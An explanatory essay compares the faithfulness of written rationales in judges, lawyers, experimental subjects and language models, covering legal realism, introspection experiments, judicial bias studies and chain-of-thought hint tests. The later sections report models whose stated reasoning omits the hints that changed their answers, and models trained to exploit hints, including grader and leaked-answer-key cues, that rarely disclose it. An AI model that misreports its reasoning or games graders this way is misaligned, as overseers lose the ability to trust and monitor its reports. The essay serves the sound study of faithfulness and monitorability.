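# Whether written rationales reflect real reasoning, in humans and in language models

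## What it means for written reasons to reflect real reasoning

Judges write opinions explaining their rulings, doctors note why they chose a treatment, and lawyers set out their advice in memoranda. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write out reasoning, sometimes before an answer and sometimes after it. A rationale is any text offered as the reasons for a decision or an answer, whether written before or after it. People use rationales to check a decision, to appeal against it, or to guess how the next case will go, and most of those uses depend on the text reporting what produced the decision. Some lawyers have doubted for about a century that rationales do this. Psychologists were running experiments on the question long before the first chatbot, and computer scientists now run similar ones on models.

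Joseph Hutcheson, in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), recalls a patent case he tried as a federal judge in Texas. The two sides disagreed over whether the device was an invention of the highest order or a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers he would read everything and then wait for a hunch. When it came, he found both invention and infringement. He then "bewordled" an opinion to support that finding, so successfully that both sides accepted the result.

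One can ask whether the reasons in that opinion are good, meaning that the law and the facts support the finding, and also whether those reasons led Hutcheson to the finding. A patent lawyer could settle the first question by reading the opinion, but not the second, which concerns what happened before Hutcheson wrote it.

### Faithfulness as a causal claim

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale correctly reports the factors and steps that caused the decision. Because faithfulness concerns causes, experimenters can test it. If a judge writes that a prior conviction decided the sentence, the same case without the conviction should tend to end in a different sentence. For language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to replace a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, they consider the statement irrelevant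 to it. Such tests can miss a real reason when a judge has two that are each sufficient alone, because removing either one does not change the sentence.

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Hutcheson's patent opinion was very plausible. Validity is whether the reasons support the conclusion. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold because he believes antibiotics kill viruses, and who writes that in the notes, has given a faithful account of a bad reason. Barez and colleagues include sound reasoning in their definition of faithfulness, so the doctor's note would count as unfaithful. Their definition combines the two questions about the patent case, which are more useful to treat separately.

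Honesty depends on what the writer believes. A liar knows the real reason and writes down another, while a person who confabulates gives a false account of their own reasons and sincerely believes it. Both rationales are unfaithful, and their wording may be identical. When researchers say that a model confabulates, they mean only that it gives a false account of its own reasons. They leave open whether sincerity applies to a model at all.

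A rationale can go wrong by leaving out a factor that mattered, by citing one that did not, or by presenting a settled conclusion as if the writer were still working it out. Post-hoc rationalization means building reasons for a conclusion already settled on other grounds, with or without any intent to deceive. All three faults can occur together in an example from Barez and colleagues. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. The third side is 13, so the answer is 30, but the question includes a false hint that the three sides add up to 32. If a model answers 32 without mentioning the hint, it leaves out what decided the answer. If it also cites the Pythagorean theorem as the ground for 32, it cites a theorem that played no part in the error. And if the hint fixed the answer from the start, the steps shown were not how the model reached it.

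Each failure requires different evidence. An experimenter can detect an omission by changing the unmentioned factor and seeing whether the decision changes, and can detect a false citation by doing the same with the factor the writer did mention. A pretended calculation is harder to detect because the experimenter has to find out when the writer settled on the conclusion.

No rationale lists every cause of a decision, and a judge's opinion doesn't need to describe the activity in the judge's brain. Barez and colleagues likewise accept that a model's written reasoning need not match its internal computation piece by piece. An omission matters when knowing the missing factor would have changed the reader's view of the decision.

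### How a language model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the question and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these steps.

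The order of reasons and answer therefore matters a good deal. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer and can draw on when answering. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, write this as a question *q*, followed by steps *C* = (*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₜ) that yield an answer *a*. In the triangle problem, once the model has written that the third side is 13, it can use that number when it adds up the sides. A model that had to give the perimeter as its first token would have to do all the arithmetic in a single round. Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

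A self-explanation is an account that a model gives of its answer, either afterward or in the answer itself. The answer, *a*, comes first, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce it. The explanation might still be accurate, but nothing guarantees that. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

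A chain of thought can shape the answer because it comes first, but its position doesn't guarantee that it does. The question alone may almost entirely determine a model's answer before the model writes the steps leading to it. Shen and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) surveys the unsettled dispute over whether chains of thought count as reasoning at all. That is a separate question, because a text can misreport a process whatever the process is called.

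People do something like each of these. They think aloud as they work, draft reasons before deciding, and write reasons up afterwards, as Hutcheson did. When drafting, a judge may try to write an opinion for one ruling, fail, and change the ruling. A model's self-explanation resembles reasons written up afterwards. Its chain of thought is probably closer to drafting than to thinking aloud, because someone thinking aloud can usually fall silent and carry on thinking, whereas the model's later steps work from the written text. The comparison with drafting is loose, since a model also computes a great deal in each round that it never writes down.

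### Judges and their hunches

The legal realists were a loose group of American judges, lawyers and professors, most active in the 1920s and 1930s, who attacked the idea that judges deduce their rulings from rules. Hutcheson had been a judge for eleven years when he wrote his article. He said he decided plain cases more or less offhand. In hard ones he studied all the material, brooded over it, and waited for the feeling that one side was right. He looked for legal categories to support the result only after that. He separated the decision from the "apologia" for it, and held that "the ratiocination appears only in the opinion". He also thought that judges could lose sight of how they had reached a decision once the case was over, in which case even a candid judge could not write it down.

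None of this troubled Hutcheson, who thought judges should decide hard cases this way. Some recent work is sympathetic. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that guides a lawyer's attention. But Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that the decisions of judges and juries depend to an enormous extent on concealed and highly personal prejudices. The opinion leaves out a trained feel for the case if Hutcheson is right, or a bias if Frank is. The losing party would care very much which it was, but could not tell from the opinion.

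The evidence in Hutcheson's article is one judge's account of how his own mind worked, and the article itself gives readers reason to doubt such accounts. Experiments on judges, such as Spamann and Klöhn's, came much later.

### The stocking experiment

The most famous evidence comes from a study described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Experimenters posing as consumer researchers in a store invited 52 passersby to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which pair was of the best quality and then explained the choice.

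People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the experimenters asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. The psychologists discovered the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They were not sure why position mattered. Perhaps shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they reach the end.

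People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving students found the story, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

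Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people report the causes of their judgments, they mostly infer what would plausibly cause such a judgment instead of looking inward. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, but its position on a table is not. If they are right, an outsider with no knowledge of the person's mind should identify the causes equally well.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a candidate for a job at a crisis center. The experimenters varied five factors, including whether the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the candidate on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Other participants, the observers, saw no file and guessed how such factors would affect their own judgments.

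For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of .94 with the true effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), and the observers' guesses reached .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Good evidence would have to show privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own decision process that an observer of the same behavior could not infer. Nisbett and Wilson expected professionals, such as admissions officers, to report accurately wherever their training specifies which factors should count, but they attributed that accuracy to remembering the rules.

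They conceded that position may have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another could have been right that it mattered more. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. And they acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

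### When people's reports can be trusted

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis so that no evidence could refute it, and had defined causes so that participants could not know them. The second objection has force, because the effect of position shows up in the tally of 52 choices. With four identical pairs, about a quarter of people would have picked the one on the right by chance, and no individual could know whether they were among them. Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics. The correlations above compare group averages, which can hide differences between people, and when Smith and Miller reanalyzed the job application study, they found clear evidence of self-knowledge. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been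 responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more recent, philosophical objection. It argues that the stocking case tests whether people know the causes of a decision process, while introspection is properly about the process itself. That may defend introspection, but it does little to defend written reasons, because someone who reads a rationale usually wants to know the causes.

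Ericsson and Simon (1980) offered the most useful reply in *Verbal Reports as Data*, because they explained when reports should be accurate. In their account, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, as they do when thinking aloud. If an experimenter asks later, or asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed relied on such questions. In some, experimenters asked people why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, or how they would have reacted under other conditions, which people could not have answered from memory.

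Reports that people give during a task are much more accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated their rule on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Such reports still often leave things out, because practiced steps become automatic and go unreported, and people stop talking under heavy mental load. Kellogg (1982), in *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?*, similarly found that people described their learning accurately when the task led them to test hypotheses deliberately, but inaccurately when they learned automatically.

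The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon found their conclusions consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's list of conditions for accurate reports. Both pairs would expect a judge to be unreliable when explaining, weeks later, why one witness seemed more believable than another. A record made during the work is more reliable, though it is better evidence of what the person thought about than of what they didn't. These conclusions don't automatically apply to language models, because they depend on how human memory works.

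### From people to language models

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers who study language software to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. They wrote mostly about an older kind of explanation, such as a heat map that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the program reached its prediction.

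Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Readers who need the explanation don't know how the model reached its answer, so they can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though none of the explanations would reflect how the system reached its answers.

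Shen and colleagues had two experts label over a thousand chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Of 790 correct answers, 185 came with reasoning that the experts labeled unfaithful, and of 393 wrong answers, 189 came with reasoning they labeled faithful. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning given with it is faithful. But the experts were judging the text, looking for signs such as skipped steps. Their close agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard tracks what happened inside the models.

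Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method of explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so a critic who looks hard enough will always find a case where the two differ. They warned against assuming that any method is transparent without testing it, and the warning fits chains of thought well. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

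### The main kinds of test

Since nobody can read faithfulness off the page, researchers have to intervene, compare many cases, or check the reasons against something else.

| Test | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (for models, the hint test) | Add a cue, find the decisions it changed, and look for it in the stated reasons | Do the reasons leave out something that mattered? |
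| Policy capturing | Estimate by regression how much each factor counts over many cases, and compare that with the stated priorities | Do stated priorities match actual ones? |
| Choice blindness and imposed answers | Secretly swap a person's choice, or write a model's answer for it, and ask for reasons | Do people and models justify choices they did not make? |
| Reasons as an intervention | Require reasons from some and not others, or alter a chain of thought partway | Does writing reasons change the decision? |
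| Records of ordinary use | Compare rationales from courts and everyday model use with patterns in the decisions | Do the same failures occur outside experiments? |
| Monitorability | Measure how well a given reader detects a specified property, such as cheating, from a model's reasoning and behavior | What can a reader learn from the reasons? |
| Scrutiny and training | Compare reasons given with and without an audience, or before and after training | Do reasons change when someone checks or rewards them? |

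## Hidden influences on professionals' decisions and written reasons

The shoppers in the stocking study had no training in judging hosiery, and little depended on their choice. Judges, by contrast, spend years learning to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. They hear both sides, and they know that other lawyers will read their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people with such training to report their reasoning accurately. Several teams have since run experiments on working judges and trial lawyers that bear on this expectation.

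Researchers usually write two versions of a case file that differ in a detail the law treats as irrelevant, then randomly assign one version to each participant. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average in politics, experience and everything else. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would produce, the detail caused the difference. The researchers then search the written reasons for any mention of it. They choose a legally irrelevant detail because its omission matters to the people affected. The losing party would want to know, for example, if the ruling depended on the defendant's nationality.

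### Two generals and one appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn had 32 US federal judges decide an appeal and write a short explanation. The appeal came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. Each judge had up to 55 minutes with an iPad that held both sides' briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision. The judges knew the study concerned legal reasoning, but not that their files differed.

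The case was adapted from the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general. In the adapted version, the defendant had organized ammunition, fuel and officers for an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was attacking civilians. A trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The appeal depended on whether that offense requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes or knowing and substantial help is enough. Both sides agreed that his help was not specifically directed, so he would go free if the law required specific direction.

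Spamann and Klöhn varied two things, one of which was the earlier ruling each judge received. Some judges received a ruling that defined the offense as requiring specific direction, and others received one that rejected this requirement. Neither ruling was binding, because the facts differed and the key passages were arguably dicta, or remarks unnecessary to the earlier court's decision.

The defendant also varied. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, chaired a nationalist party, mocked the tribunal, and told the trial court that his "only regret about the war" was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Remorse can properly affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether a general aided a crime years earlier.

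The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces every judge's ruling and reasons. Its entries give these counts of judges who upheld the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent favoring the defense | Precedent favoring the prosecution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Both | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

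The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 87% of the time and Horvat's 41% of the time, a gap of 45 percentage points before rounding. Spamann and Klöhn calculate that a gap that large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time if the defendant had made no difference. The precedent had no detectable effect, and judges upheld the conviction slightly less often when the precedent favored the prosecution. Law professors surveyed about the experiment had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

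The written reasons would have misled a reader on both points. Twenty judges discussed the precedent; half followed it and half explained why they need not. Many discussed policy, such as the danger of criminalizing ordinary military aid or of letting commanders escape because they were far from the killing. None gave the defendant's nationality or character as a ground for the ruling. The only judge to mention his attitude upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". That remark can't explain the gap, because that judge ruled against the sympathetic defendant.

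The experiment doesn't establish that the legal reasons had no effect on the rulings. Thirty-two judges are too few to rule out a moderate effect of precedent, and the effect of the policy arguments is unknown because every judge read much the same ones. A judge repelled by Vuković might also have found the prosecution's reading of the law more convincing as a result, and ruled on that basis. The opinion would then report a real step in the decision but omit the influence of the defendant's character.

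### What the gap says about any one judge

Each judge saw only one defendant, so no one knows how any particular judge would have treated the other. The group figures do allow an estimate of how many rulings depended on the defendant. Suppose that drawing Vuković instead of Horvat could only push a judge toward upholding the conviction, never away from it. Then 41% of judges would have upheld it for either man and 13% would have reversed it for either. The remaining 46% would have ruled according to which man they drew. Among the 13 judges who upheld Vuković's conviction, the number who would have freed Horvat is

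13 × (0.87 − 0.41) / 0.87 ≈ 7.

The 13 opinions don't show which judges were the seven, so a judge accused of bias on this evidence could fairly answer that they were one of the other six. Showing every judge both versions may not help, because a judge would recognize the repeated appeal and probably rule the same way to be consistent. Finding out what sways a particular judge requires many decisions by that judge.

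The estimate of seven is also rough. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 45-point gap, calculated from the counts above, runs from about 16 to 75 points. In three entries the ruling contradicts the reasons, apparently because the judge pressed the wrong button. Correcting those rulings shrinks the gap to 40 points. Several judges complained about the time limit. One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that normal review time could have completely changed the outcome.

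The two files differed in the city under attack as well as in the generals' manners. The group that Vuković supplied was besieging Sarajevo, while Horvat's was shelling Mostar. Memories of news reports about the siege of Sarajevo may have influenced some judges. Their written reasons would still have left out an influence, but it would not have been dislike of an unrepentant man.

### Weaker effects and no effects

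Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the appeal to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. A 45-point gap should have been easy to find again, but the 299 judges with usable rulings upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction only nine points more often. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The 299 include the American judges, so the gap across the other six countries must have been smaller still. Researchers have since given the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

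Precedent shifted the rulings by only five or six points, which could easily be chance. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the effect was ten or eleven points, which could also be chance. If the effect really is larger for these judges, citing a precedent is at least weak evidence of having relied on it.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, did not find the sympathy effect. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They had registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favorable analysis after seeing the data. Having a reason to sympathize with a party made no detectable difference to the judges' decisions. The law itself also made little difference, so the null result on sympathy is not strong evidence that legal reasoning drove the decisions.

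Hornuf and Klöhn (2018), in *Do Judges Hate Speculators?*, review two other studies that used shorter cases and more judges and reached opposite results. Wistrich and colleagues tested more than 1,800 American judges and found that they favored likable parties in every hypothetical case, sometimes by a lot, although critics doubt that the likable details were legally irrelevant in all of them. Kahan and colleagues (2016) tested whether the cultural outlooks of 253 state judges affected how they read the law. The judges disagreed sharply about climate change and legalizing marijuana, but those differences had no effect on their legal judgments. Their outlooks did affect how they assessed risks outside the law. In their legal judgments, the judges resisted the influence of their outlooks better than 284 law students did, but not significantly better than 217 lawyers.

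Hornuf and Klöhn tested whether judges are biased against speculators. Practicing lawyers in Germany had told them that a bank could defeat an investor's claim by convincing the judge that the investor was a reckless speculator. Published opinions also suggested a bias. A court in Stuttgart, for example, had contrasted the rational, "reasonable" investor with the speculative one. Hornuf and Klöhn wrote three civil cases in which a person sues for damages, and asked whether that person's own carelessness should reduce the award. In one version of each case the person was a speculator, and in the other a doctor, an inventor or a long-term investor. The 185 judges who decided the cases did not punish the speculator, although lawyers and law students predicted that they would. A separate group of 170 lawyers, deciding the same cases, showed weak signs of the bias.

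A reader can also make the opposite mistake of taking a hostile phrase in an opinion as a sign of what drove the ruling. A judge who doesn't mention a factor that had no effect isn't hiding an influence. The experiments don't show how often judges in general hide improper influences. The cultural outlooks Kahan studied and the likable parties Wistrich studied are different kinds of pressure, and training may protect against one better than the other.

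### Finding law for either result

A judge who leans toward a result on improper grounds still has to justify it in an opinion that other lawyers will accept. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, used experiments on serving Chinese judges to study how this is done. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence the judges. The judges then justified the results by interpreting legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome and by adjusting their view of whether a law applied. They also inferred or denied that one event caused another, or that the second event was foreseeable, and drew different conclusions from the facts.

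Suppose a cyclist sues the city after hitting a pothole that it had known about for a week. A judge who likes the cyclist can write that a week was ample time for a repair and that an accident was foreseeable. A judge who dislikes the cyclist can write that a week is reasonable for a busy road crew and that a careful rider would have seen the hole. Either opinion could seem sound to a careful reader, and neither judge would need to misstate a fact.

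In the American opinions in the *Online Appendix*, two judges assigned Horvat's case accepted that the law does not require specific direction, which was the only point in dispute. They reversed his conviction anyway because they thought his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. A judge assigned Vuković's case wrote that the offense does require specific direction. Both sides agreed that this requirement should have freed him, but the judge upheld the conviction by treating help he gave after he knew about the sniping as specifically intended.

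The judges used the word "dicta" just as flexibly. One upheld Vuković's conviction by dismissing the defense's precedent as dicta. Another, who was given the precedent that favored the prosecution, conceded that its key passage was also dicta and proposed making it binding law. All these judges may have been sincere, and haste may explain the odder arguments. But a reader checking whether the opinions make legal sense would not learn that the judges had treated two generals differently for the same conduct.

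### Race and jury selection

During jury selection in American trials, each side can use a limited number of peremptory challenges to remove prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these challenges to exclude jurors because of race, and later decisions extended the rule to defense lawyers. If one side suspects a racial motive, the other must give a race-neutral reason on the spot, and the trial judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

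Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, point out that the Batson procedure for challenging jury strikes assumes that race can bias strikes and that judges can detect this bias by asking for reasons. They tested both assumptions on college students, advanced law students and practicing attorneys. Race influenced which prospective jurors participants removed, and participants typically gave race-neutral justifications that concealed its influence.

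The law review article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* describes an experiment in which participants compared two prospective jurors, one familiar with police misconduct and the other skeptical of statistics. Either trait might worry a prosecutor. The experimenters varied which of the two was Black. Participants challenged the same juror 77% of the time when the juror was Black and 53% when the juror was White, yet 96% of participants gave one of those two traits as their most important reason. These percentages do not measure how practicing attorneys in particular behave.

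This arrangement makes a false explanation almost impossible to catch, because the reason a participant gives is true of the juror and is one a lawyer may properly use. A judge who checks whether the juror is familiar with police misconduct will find that they are. The judge needs to know whether the lawyer would have removed a White juror with the same background, but cannot make that comparison in a single courtroom. Records of real jury selection sometimes allow an approximate comparison, though without random assignment.

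The evidence on race is less consistent for attorneys alone. *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges* (Kennard, 2011) reports two studies in which a prospective juror's race affected attorneys' choices, but the bias was against White jurors. Kennard noted that this contradicted earlier research. Both projects found that race can sway attorneys, but they give no stable estimate of the effect's size or direction. Kennard also found that race was less likely to affect the choice when attorneys were explicitly warned about *Batson*. Attorneys therefore probably have some control over the influence, though they may not have known it was there.

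### Why the reasons are silent

A judge or lawyer may leave an influence out of their written reasons because they don't know about it, because they are hiding it, or because people in their position don't write such things down. An experiment that counts mentions of a factor can show that it was left out, but not why.

Convention is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because China has a written rule about citing precedent. The Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small number of officially selected cases. In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their rulings. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges and added a third, much stronger precedent, which was the tribunal's actual decision to free Perišić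 with the names disguised. Judges who received it reversed the conviction 60% of the time, compared with 14% and 18% for the two weaker precedents. The judges spent three times as long reading precedent as reading statutes, but only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

American judges cited precedents that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while Chinese judges mostly didn't mention one that did affect theirs. The Americans may be no less responsive to precedent, since they never saw the strong one and the two weaker precedents produced similar results in China. But the results do show how local custom can lead judges to include or omit citations with little regard to what influenced them. A Chinese lawyer who knows the custom won't take a lack of citations to mean that precedent was unimportant, but the losing side still can't argue that the court misread a case it never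 named.

Deliberate concealment is harder to establish. The American judges had little to fear, since Spamann had promised not to record their names and to destroy any handwritten answers after transcribing them. But a judge who knew he despised Vuković would be unlikely to say so in an opinion, even an anonymous one. Sommers and Norton doubted that attorneys who consciously used race would admit it. They also thought people could explain their choices persuasively without knowing that race had influenced them.

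There is some reason to think that professionals may be unaware of what influences their decisions. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, surveys experiments in which people facing ambiguous evidence form a tentative interpretation, then use it to reassess the evidence, until the two fit together. People can become partisan in this way while believing they are impartial, as happened when experimenters randomly assigned participants to represent one side of a dispute. A judge influenced in this way by a first impression of the defendant might sincerely believe that only the legal arguments had been persuasive.

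*Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar result for people choosing between candidates. Participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified the choice. In a second study, justifications arose while people were still evaluating the candidates, not only as strategic additions after the choice. "Post-hoc rationalization" is an awkward name for this, because the preference and the reasons for it may form together.

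Each explanation calls for a different response. If convention keeps an influence out of written reasons, a court could change its citation rules. Tougher questioning might catch some lawyers who are hiding their motives. Neither would help with a judge who doesn't know what swayed them, so changing how the decision is made may work better. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were less affected by material that made them dislike the defendant.

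## Hidden influences on language models' answers and stated reasoning

Researchers look for hidden influences on language models much as Spamann and Klöhn did with judges. For models, the irrelevant detail is usually a hint, a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer.

### A hint test, step by step

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and records the answers. She then asks each question again in a fresh conversation, adding that a professor favors one of the options. That option is always wrong and never the one the model chose before. This time, 76 answers stay the same, 20 switch to the professor's option, and 4 switch to another option.

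She examines the 20 answers that moved to the professor's option. The chain of thought mentions the professor in 5 of them and discusses only the question in the other 15, so the disclosure rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 76 unchanged answers because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

Some of the 20 would have switched without the professor. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and adding any sentence to a prompt can tip an answer that was close. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, correct for this by counting the switches to options that the hint didn't name. In the example there were 4, spread over two options, so accidents landed on each of those options about twice. Probably about 2 of the 20 switches to the professor's option were accidents as well. If *p* is the share of answers that switch to the hinted option,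 *q* the share that switch to another option, and *n* the number of options, the share of hinted switches that the hint really caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p) = 1 − 0.04 / (2 × 0.20) = 0.9.

Dividing the raw rate by α gives 0.25 / 0.9, or about 28%. The correction is larger when a hint is weaker. If only 4 answers had switched to the professor's option and 4 had gone elsewhere, α would be 0.5 and the corrected rate would be twice the raw rate. The corrected rate describes the whole group, like the estimate that about seven of 13 judges would have freed Horvat, so it doesn't show which of the 20 answers the hint changed.

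The tests in *CRoS* (2026) make it less likely that a model gives the hinted answer by chance. They use open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, and keep only those that the model first answered correctly.

Another language model usually judges whether a chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the grading model assigns one of three labels: not mentioned, mentioned, or influential. Suppose the user remarks, "I keep coming back to C." A chain of thought that notes the remark and then argues for C only on the merits is labeled "mentioned". It is labeled "influential" only if some step uses the remark as a reason, for instance to break a tie. A reader of the "mentioned" chain would know that the user suggested C, but would wrongly conclude that the suggestion made no difference.

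A good score on a hint test doesn't certify a chain of thought. A model can mention the professor and misreport everything else.

### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and biased the prompts, some by attributing an answer to an expert and others by including worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these biases systematically shifted the models' answers and that the chains of thought never mentioned them. Position also swayed the shoppers in the stocking experiment, who didn't mention it either.

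Those models wrote out their reasoning in response to a prompt. Reasoning models write much more of it, so their text might be more likely to include the hint. Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek. They used six kinds of hint on exam questions from MMLU, which spans 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Two kinds were social hints, which were an expert's opinion and an answer the model had supposedly given before. Three others gave the answer away in the question's metadata, in grading code, or in material supposedly obtained without permission. The sixth marked the answer with a visual pattern.

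When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. This is evidence against the idea that models omit the hint for brevity, though a hard question might both lengthen the reasoning and make models more likely to use the hint.

Chen and colleagues also studied the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its final answers without grading its reasoning. According to Young, this training improved disclosure modestly at first and then stopped helping. When the training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

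### Twelve open-weight models

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind. Five kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers in total. The sixth, which moved the target answer to position A, changed only 186. Young left it out of the comparison of hints because it added no words for a model to mention in its reasoning.

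Claude Sonnet 4 graded the chains of thought and judged that 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. Young also graded the chains by a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the chains that had none to a panel of three other models.

| Kind of hint | What the prompt claimed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's grading | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
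|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | An expert Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | The question's answer key lists it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | It came from an answer key opened without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

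The two columns differ most for the professor hint. Nearly all the chains that this hint swayed contained words like "the professor believes", which was enough for the keyword method to count them. Young asked Sonnet a stricter question, whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and Sonnet answered no for almost half the chains. In a companion paper, Young found that some grading methods agreed about this hint barely more often than they would by chance.

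The published figures don't support Young's claim that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the keyword method, at 98.9%, but seventh by Sonnet's grading, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash is last by both methods, but a buyer choosing between two models in the middle of the list would learn little from these rates.

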